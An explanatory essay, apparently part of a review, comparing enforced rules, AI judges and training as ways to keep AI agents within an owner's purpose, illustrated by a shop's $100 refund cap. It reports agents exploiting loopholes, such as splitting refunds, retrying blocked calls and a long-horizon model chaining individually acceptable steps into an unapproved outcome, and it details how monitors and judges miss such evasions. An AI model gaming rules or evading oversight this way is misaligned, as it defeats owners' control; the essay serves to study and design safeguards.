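In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) covered the retail, airline and telecom tasks with 45 rules written in Lean and proved that their gate admits a call only if the rules permit it. The gate takes its facts from the database and a log of earlier events, so an agent can't pass a check by claiming that the customer has agreed. If evidence is missing, the gate blocks the call. They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

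| Study | Measure | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Tasks completed, gpt-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| | Same, repeated with new random seeds | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| | Tasks completed, gpt-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Sankar and colleagues | Forbidden calls carried out | at least 33 | 0 |
| | Tasks completed, gate only refuses | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| | Tasks completed, gate also gives the reason | 72.7% | 70.9% |

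The gates worked as intended, blocking every call that the Lean rules forbid. They reduced task completion only slightly, and when the gate's output included the reason for blocking a call, the 1.8-point drop was within the range of chance.

Sankar and colleagues' gate blocked 1,702 calls across its two versions, but that count overstates how much harm it prevented. Agents often repeated a blocked call, and 551 of the blocked calls were invalid, mostly attempts by telecom agents to use tools on the customer's own phone. Without a gate, 33 forbidden calls ran and changed the database, in 28 of the 1,390 episodes.

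This low rate may explain why the gate didn't raise task success there. A gate can raise success only on tasks the agent would otherwise have spoiled, and gpt-4o-mini spoiled airline tasks much more often. Most of the gain that Reddy and colleagues found came from the 26 tasks where a gate intervened, on which success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Gates didn't help in a test on retail tasks, whose tools already refuse many forbidden requests. The gpt-5.2 result is based on five trials per task with no repetition, and the researchers call it suggestive.

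A gate's usefulness depends on its rule. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none of which appeared in the benchmark's reference solutions. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were in the reference solutions, so its rule was much too broad. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, which could make the results look better than they would on new tasks.

Gates can be especially useful when a customer lies. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. In runs with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, the gated agents solved the task all 16 times, while the agents without gates solved it at most once in 16. The gate looks up the booking, so the customer's story doesn't affect the result. In another task, however, the agent repeatedly got the same refusal and never found a permitted way to finish.

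Gates on tool calls don't limit what an agent says. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues used a gate that let agents read records but not change them. Attacks that directly told the agent to do harm succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. But some attacks needed only a harmful reply, such as medical advice that ignored an allergy. In the customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that worked through the reply succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the gate and 41.0% without it. The gate also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of these tasks required changing a record.

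A refusal can also help an agent get around a rule. Sankar and colleagues built a search that looks for a permitted call similar to a refused one. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 calls the gate refused because of a wrong value, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of the corrections were sensible, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. But in the shop, the same search could turn a refused refund of $270 into a permitted one of $100, and the assistant could then ask for another. Sankar and colleagues require each correction to preserve the user's intent, but here the user is the customer, who wants the full $270. The search ran only on recorded refusals after the episodes had ended, so no agent received its suggestions.

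### How permitted steps add up

An enforcer that checks one action at a time can still control a whole sequence of actions. Let $I$ be the set of situations the owner accepts. If the agent starts in $I$, and every action the rule permits in $I$ leads to another situation in $I$, then the agent stays in $I$ no matter how many actions it takes.

The cap of $100 per call fails this test. The owner accepts the shop's situation after one $90 refund, but the cap allows a second refund, which leaves the shop in a situation the owner doesn't accept.

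A shield would fix this by including the total refunded in its model. After the first $90, it would offer the assistant only refunds of $10 or less, because it computes the set $W$ so that no permitted step leads out of it. But the model must include everything the rule's purpose depends on. If it tracks refunds but not store credit, the assistant can stay inside $W$ and still give the customer $270.

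This is harder for general-purpose agents, because the acceptable sequences of actions change with each request. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside material. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, a simple list of permitted tools would include the payment tool and so allow any sum to any recipient. Sapien's policy instead requires the agent to read the transactions first, then allows payments only to senders and for amounts listed there. The policy must also limit the number of payments, because otherwise the agent could refund the same person twice, with each payment matching a real transaction.

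Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on which model wrote the policies. Lists of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87%. Tasks in Toolathlon take dozens of steps, and the attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs. There, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks and the lists ruled out 32.4%. These figures describe the worst case, and an agent that resists manipulation would fall for fewer attacks.

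Sapien's agents completed almost as many tasks as agents without a policy, between one and five fewer of the 97 on AgentDojo. Some failures came from rules that were too literal. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as written in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing the policy took time.

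On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of the content. For example, an attacker might have the agent write a false summary to the file where the user wanted a true one. The agent makes the correct sequence of calls, and the policy has no rule that a program can check to distinguish the false summary from a true one.

Long tasks give an agent many more sequences of actions to try. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), a model built to work alone for long periods took steps during limited internal use that could each look acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and changed its safeguards. A monitor now reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions for signs that it is getting around a limit, in addition to the checks on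 single actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. The company published no rates, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the monitor is. The monitor also can't offer the guarantee of a hard rule, because it has to judge what a sequence of actions is leading towards and can be wrong.

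### Loopholes in instructions

The gate studies don't show why an agent splits a refund. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 experiments by Choi and colleagues, in which a model that had identified what the user meant by "some" often handed over a single object anyway. Other results make a simple misunderstanding less likely. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models that did this most, still gave one object when they had 10,000 to spare, and the object's price made no clear difference. The models had no trouble with the card game's rules either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed rules with only one reading 93% of the time, although this always lost it points, but it favoured the higher-scoring reading when a rule had two.

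The researchers also used 36 stories that psychologists had written to study loopholes in people. In one, somebody asks a worker to put some paper in the printer, and the worker can fill it, refuse, or use the loophole of adding a single sheet. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash again chose the loophole more often than other models. People's choices in such stories depend on whether the request comes from a boss or a subordinate, but the models' choices didn't consistently depend on this. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, which were trained for long reasoning, mostly didn't exploit the word "some", so better reasoning doesn't automatically make a model exploit more loopholes.

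These results show that some models can state a person's purpose correctly and still choose an action that fits the person's words but defeats that purpose. So telling the shop's assistant what the refund cap is for may not be enough to stop it from splitting refunds.

The experiment by Choi and colleagues still differs a lot from a case where a rule is enforced. Their models had to interpret "some", which has more than one reading. The refund cap has a single meaning that the enforcer applies, so an assistant that splits a refund has found another permitted action, not a looser reading of the rule. Choi and colleagues also gave their models the competing goal by telling them to keep as many objects as possible, whereas the shop's assistant gets its goal from a customer's complaint. And each model answered once, without feedback, while an agent facing an enforced rule can try again after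 a refusal.

Enforcement could make loopholes either more or less common than in these experiments. A model can openly disobey an instruction but not an enforced rule, so if it still pursues the conflicting goal, it can only use the permitted ways around the rule. But a refusal that includes a reason may lead the model to comply. When refusals from Sankar and colleagues' gate included what was missing, agents more often looked up the customer or obtained confirmation and then repeated the call. The number of refused actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48.

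An experiment on the shop's refund cap could settle more than either kind of study has. Researchers would give an assistant the same $270 claims with the cap enforced, with the cap only written in its instructions, and with no cap. In a separate conversation, they would ask it what the owner wants. An assistant that refunds item by item out of habit would split payments in all three conditions. If it split them only when there was a cap, and correctly described what the owner wants, its behavior would be much harder to excuse as a mistake.

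## Repairing rules, and what a hard guarantee is worth

Whatever makes the shop's assistant split refunds, the owner can tighten the rule, write a rule about totals or outcomes, add a trained model that judges whether permitted refunds serve the cap's purpose, or train the assistant itself to serve that purpose. The table compares these repairs for the $100 cap.

| Repair | What it closes | What it blocks wrongly | What it leaves open |
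|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter rule: one refund per order | Repeated refunds on an order | A second refund when a second lamp turns out to be broken | Store credit, replacement goods |
| Rule on totals: no more than $100 of value per order until somebody opens the claim | Splitting, in every form the total counts | Obvious claims above $100 when nobody is free to look | Value the total omits, claims that somebody opened but didn't read |
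| Learned judge on top of the cap | Most evasions, including some that nobody foresaw | A share of honest refunds | The evasions it misses |
| Training the assistant on the purpose | Nothing for certain, though evasions should become rarer | Honest claims, if the assistant becomes too cautious | Situations unlike those in training |

### Tighter rules and rules on outcomes

A tighter rule is as exact as the one it replaces, and patching can end if all the attractive evasions share a feature that the enforcer can check. Patching is less promising when the outputs are programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved, so no checker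 can currently certify it.

Pérez-Acle proves that any checkable rulebook of $n$ bits that approves only safe programs omits a safe one of about $n$ bits, so even a longer rulebook will miss some safe programs. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggested that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. A shop can work with an incomplete list of approved scripts, as long as the list is checkable and includes every script the shop has to run and no harmful ones.

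Tight rules also stop legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that predict which permissions a task needs and withhold the rest, in effect writing a tight rule for each task. One fine-tuned classifier withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of tasks, and those tasks would fail if the system enforced its predictions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 11%, but the unneeded permissions it granted posed a greater risk.

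Many purposes can't be expressed in the enforcer's language. Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often write security rules in a file of plain-English instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that the agent's built-in controls could express at most about 16.6% of these rules, and a check by human annotators suggested that the true share is lower. The controls can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but they can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what a file contains.

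A rule on outcomes comes closer to the owner's purpose but needs a model of how actions lead to outcomes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without such a model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For the shop, the model would have to cover credit and replacement goods as well as refunds.

Errors in the model weaken the guarantee as tasks get longer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps supports a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ that the rule holds in the real world. For a 1,000-step task with an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is only 37%. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors would do no harm, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

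### A judge of purpose

The owner could keep the cap and add a model as a judge, which would read each sequence of refunds the cap permits, together with the complaint, and block any that seems to defeat the cap's purpose. If the judge can only block refunds, the hard guarantee still holds, because the shop pays only what both the cap and the judge allow. But the judge can't help when the cap is too strict. To release the $150 that a warehouse clerk has confirmed, it would need the power to override the cap, and the limit would then be only as reliable as the judge.

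Suppose a rule permits 1,000 refund sequences, 40 of which defeat its purpose. A judge that catches 90% of those 40 and wrongly blocks 5% of the other 960 will catch 36, miss 4 and block 48 legitimate sequences. More than half of the 84 sequences it blocks will therefore be legitimate.

Let $\pi$ be the share of sequences that defeat the purpose, $c$ the share of these that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of legitimate sequences that it blocks. The number of legitimate sequences blocked for each evasion caught is

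$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi\,c}.$$

In the example, the judge blocks 48 legitimate sequences and catches 36 evasions, or about 1.3 legitimate sequences blocked for each evasion caught. It therefore saves the shop money if stopping an evasion saves more than 1.3 times what a wrongly blocked refund costs. If only 4 sequences in 1,000 defeated the rule's purpose, the same judge would block about 14 legitimate ones for each evasion it caught.

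Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge of this type, which Anthropic runs in Claude Code. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and decides whether the user authorised each one. A quick filter that leans towards blocking comes first, and a slower stage reasons through whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and both stages together 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6%, and both stages together missed 17%.

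These rates depend heavily on the cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test in which authorised and unauthorised targets lay close together. The judge missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the others. The table applies all these rates to the 40 evasions and 960 legitimate sequences. Because the rates come from coding commands rather than refunds, the table shows only what such error rates would mean for the shop.

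| Judge | Evasions caught | Evasions missed | Legitimate sequences blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 36 | 4 | 48 |
| Claude Code, quick filter only | 37 | 3 | 82 |
| Claude Code, both stages | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Code, both stages, ambiguous cases | 8 | 32 | 190 |

Split refunds are probably more like the ambiguous cases than the others. One refund split into three of $90 looks much like separate refunds for three broken lamps, so the judge has to tell apart two sequences that differ only in the circumstances behind them.

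The owner could send the 84 blocked sequences to a manager, who would have 84 claims to read instead of 1,000. But people who approve requests all day often stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

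If the shop's managers did no better, they would stop only 5 of the 36 evasions in their queue. They would probably do better, since nearly half of that queue would deserve a refusal, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects. The company that sells the judge paid for and published the comparison, which is another reason for caution.

### Why the judge is a proxy

A judge of purpose has only evidence about the purpose to work from. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but mistook some sign of approval for consent to that particular action. For example, it might treat a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as consent for the agent to overwrite the project's history. A judge in the shop might likewise treat "as agreed with your manager" in a customer's email as approval.

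*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) isolated this problem in guardrails that look for actions driven by outside text. In its example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice and either supplies her account number or leaves the agent to look it up with a tool. The payment is equally legitimate either way, but in all 24 matched cases the guardrail's score moved towards "attack" when the information came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than changing the payment to an unauthorised one did.

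The score does respond to attacks, but it measures where information came from, which is only loosely related to what the user authorised. Ahad and colleagues also tested a guardrail with a different design. Turning it on cut the attack success rate from 16% to zero, but it also cut the agent's utility score from 60% to 28%. An owner would have to value blocking those attacks highly to accept that loss.

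Judges can differ a good deal in accuracy on the same question. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guardrail models recognise that the same operation can be acceptable in one case and not in another, depending on what the user has authorised. Three models judged both cases correctly in 4, 23 and 20 of the 24 test pairs.

Goodhart's law applies to the judge as it did to the cap, because the assistant's refunds now have to get past the judge. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its judge, so the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure could be much lower, because a judge's errors on similar requests are unlikely to be independent and Anthropic tells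 the agent not to work around a refusal.

A judge can also block bad actions without helping the agent complete its task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had two small open-weight models check their own proposed actions against a written policy in simulated airline and retail work. The checks caught up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a block, they completed the task at most 21% of the time, and the checks made each conversation use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The design let an action through after three rejections, so it was not a hard rule. Stronger models probably recover more often, and Anthropic reports that its agent usually finds a safer route after a refusal.

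### Training the assistant on the purpose

Training reduces the number of evasions the model produces, so the judge has fewer to catch and becomes less useful. If training cut evasions from 40 to 4 in 1,000, the judge in the example would block about 50 legitimate sequences for every 3 or 4 evasions it caught.

The closest measurement comes from a test of outside attacks that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which planted malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. Without a judge, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a judge, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83%. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the judge, although the comparison doesn't show which part of training was responsible. Resisting a stranger's instructions is also easier to define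 than respecting the purpose of a refund cap, because in the shop the request to break the rule comes from the person the assistant is there to help.

Training on a written purpose is also difficult because models interpret the same text differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the choice of base model could change the results of training on the same written principles. It proposes rewriting each principle until a simulated group of interpreters agrees on its meaning, or limiting which interpretations a model may adopt, as courts do with their conventions for reading statutes. But the interpreters could agree on a reading the owner didn't intend. A trained assistant might also understand the purpose but not act on it, as some models did when a user asked for "some" objects. Training therefore gives the owner no guarantee, so it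 can supplement the cap but can't replace it where one large error would be intolerable.

### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers face the same choice between an exact rule, such as a speed limit, and a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. Rules therefore usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply.

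Suppose the refund rule takes $2,000 of staff time to write and then costs almost nothing to apply. If having a manager judge each claim costs $4, the rule becomes cheaper after 500 claims. If a trained judge costs two cents per claim, the rule becomes cheaper only after 100,000. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) claims that AI reverses the usual balance of costs, because rules are too brittle for complex environments. This calculation leaves out wrong decisions, including the 4 missed evasions and the 48 blocked customers.

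The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended rigid rules on other grounds. He described a rule as a generalisation that people keep following even where it doesn't serve its purpose. A minimum drinking age, for instance, lets irresponsible adults drink and stops responsible teenagers from drinking. As DeCew explains in a review of his work, Schauer didn't regard such a rule as defective. Its rigidity leaves the decision with the person who wrote it rather than whoever applies it. That is a good reason for an owner who doesn't trust an assistant's judgement to cap the refunds it can give. The owner loses that protection if the assistant can set the cap aside whenever the cap's purpose seems to allow it.

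Taxpayers can satisfy every detailed provision of tax law with a series of transactions that has no point except to avoid tax, so many countries have added general anti-avoidance rules to the exact ones. The United Kingdom's version, in the Finance Act 2013, applies if it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement, and if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority has to prove both, and it must seek the opinion of an independent panel before it acts.

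This resembles adding a judge on top of the refund cap. The exact rule still settles the routine cases, and the test of purpose applies to a whole series of permitted steps. It also has a similar drawback, since honest taxpayers can't be sure in advance which arrangements will pass. The British test is also useful for AI because it depends on what an observer could reasonably conclude, so an owner could apply it to a split refund without first establishing whether the assistant intended anything.

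The comparison fails in other ways too. A tax authority can recover the money years later and impose a penalty, so taxpayers have a reason to avoid borderline arrangements. The shop may never recover a refund, and the assistant loses nothing if it misjudges, unless its developers use the error in training. A court also hears arguments and gives reasons that later courts follow, and a higher court can correct its mistakes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed why this matters with the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) uses his example to argue that definitions alone only lead to more definitions, and that a general rule gets its meaning from decided cases. An AI judge may also learn from cases, but nobody can look up which ones it followed.

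Companies can also exploit the wording of laws about AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) considers how a developer might escape the European Union's AI Act by adding a "veneer" of rule-based software or human involvement, so that its product no longer meets the Act's definition of an AI system. It recommends tightening the Act to state explicitly that such designs remain covered. Explicit rules inside a product can therefore help a company avoid a law, as well as serve as a safeguard.

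### The dispute over symbolic guarantees

Some researchers argue that trustworthy AI requires symbolic components, meaning explicit rules, models or proofs that a machine can check. Dalrymple and colleagues claim that testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful systems. They cite ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release, despite months of testing. They propose that every safety-critical system come with a mathematical description of acceptable effects, a model of the world, and a verifier that connects the two.

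Defenders of hard rules give three main reasons for them. The guarantee is exact for whatever the rule covers, regardless of what the system beneath it has learned. Outsiders can audit it. And when something goes wrong, the fault is often in a text that people can read and correct, such as the overly broad baggage rule in the airline experiments. Correcting that rule once would have fixed every later run, while nobody knows how to find the equivalent of such a rule in a neural network.

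Critics reply that the written rule becomes the point of failure. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns of false assurance, where a system provably meets a formal rule that doesn't match what people meant. It also reports that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the problem is difficult because only the user can say whether a specification is right. A perfect compliance record makes matters worse if it discourages people from asking the user.

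Both sides accept that a proof covers only what it states. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable under strong optimisation. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) proposes a system built around explicit rules, and it starts from the observation that AI models exploit loopholes. The sides disagree mainly about how much of what matters people can write down, and whether people will notice what they left out.

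How much people can write down depends on the domain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with devices that have a narrow purpose, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves limits on an agent's actions that hold however badly the agent behaves, provided every action with an outside effect passes through the verified checkpoint. It excludes honesty and manipulation because these depend on what a message means. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that proofs covering only part of a system are still worthwhile, since each one reduces the number of ways an agent could exploit the system. But as with the refund patches, removing some of these ways helps little while an attractive one remains.

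Exact limits are most valuable when they bound the total damage. Suppose the shop's payment system blocks refunds beyond a total of $2,000 a day. The limit applies to good and bad refunds alike, but no mistake by the assistant, the judge or a tired manager can lose more than $2,000 a day through refunds. Neither a judge with a 10% miss rate nor a well-trained assistant can guarantee that. This is the strongest reason for including hard rules even when nobody can write the purpose down.

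Evidence is mixed on whether people will notice a bad rule. Readers caught many weak Dafny contracts, but only a review of the proof revealed the contradiction in the Fresnel theorem. Rules that people can read are therefore easier to correct, but reading alone doesn't find every fault. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by generating cases where two candidate rules give different results, so that a person can choose between concrete outcomes instead of studying formulas.

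Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, added policies to an IBM agent that handled 26 business tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 46.2% with no policies to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. Some of the policies blocked actions, but others added step-by-step guidance or warnings about unreliable tools to the model's input. The gain therefore shows that telling an agent how to do its work is useful, but it is weak evidence about the value of enforcement and doesn't settle the dispute either. The policies also seem to address failures seen on the same tasks, so the gain could be smaller on others.

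The worry about a perfect compliance record is easier to address, because the owner can read a random sample of the permitted sequences. If 40 in 1,000 are bad, a sample of 100 contains at least one of them about 99% of the time. If the judge then removes 84 sequences, including 36 of the bad ones, a sample of 100 from the remaining 916 contains at least one of the last four only 37% of the time. So as the judge improves, someone has to read more sequences to learn what it misses.
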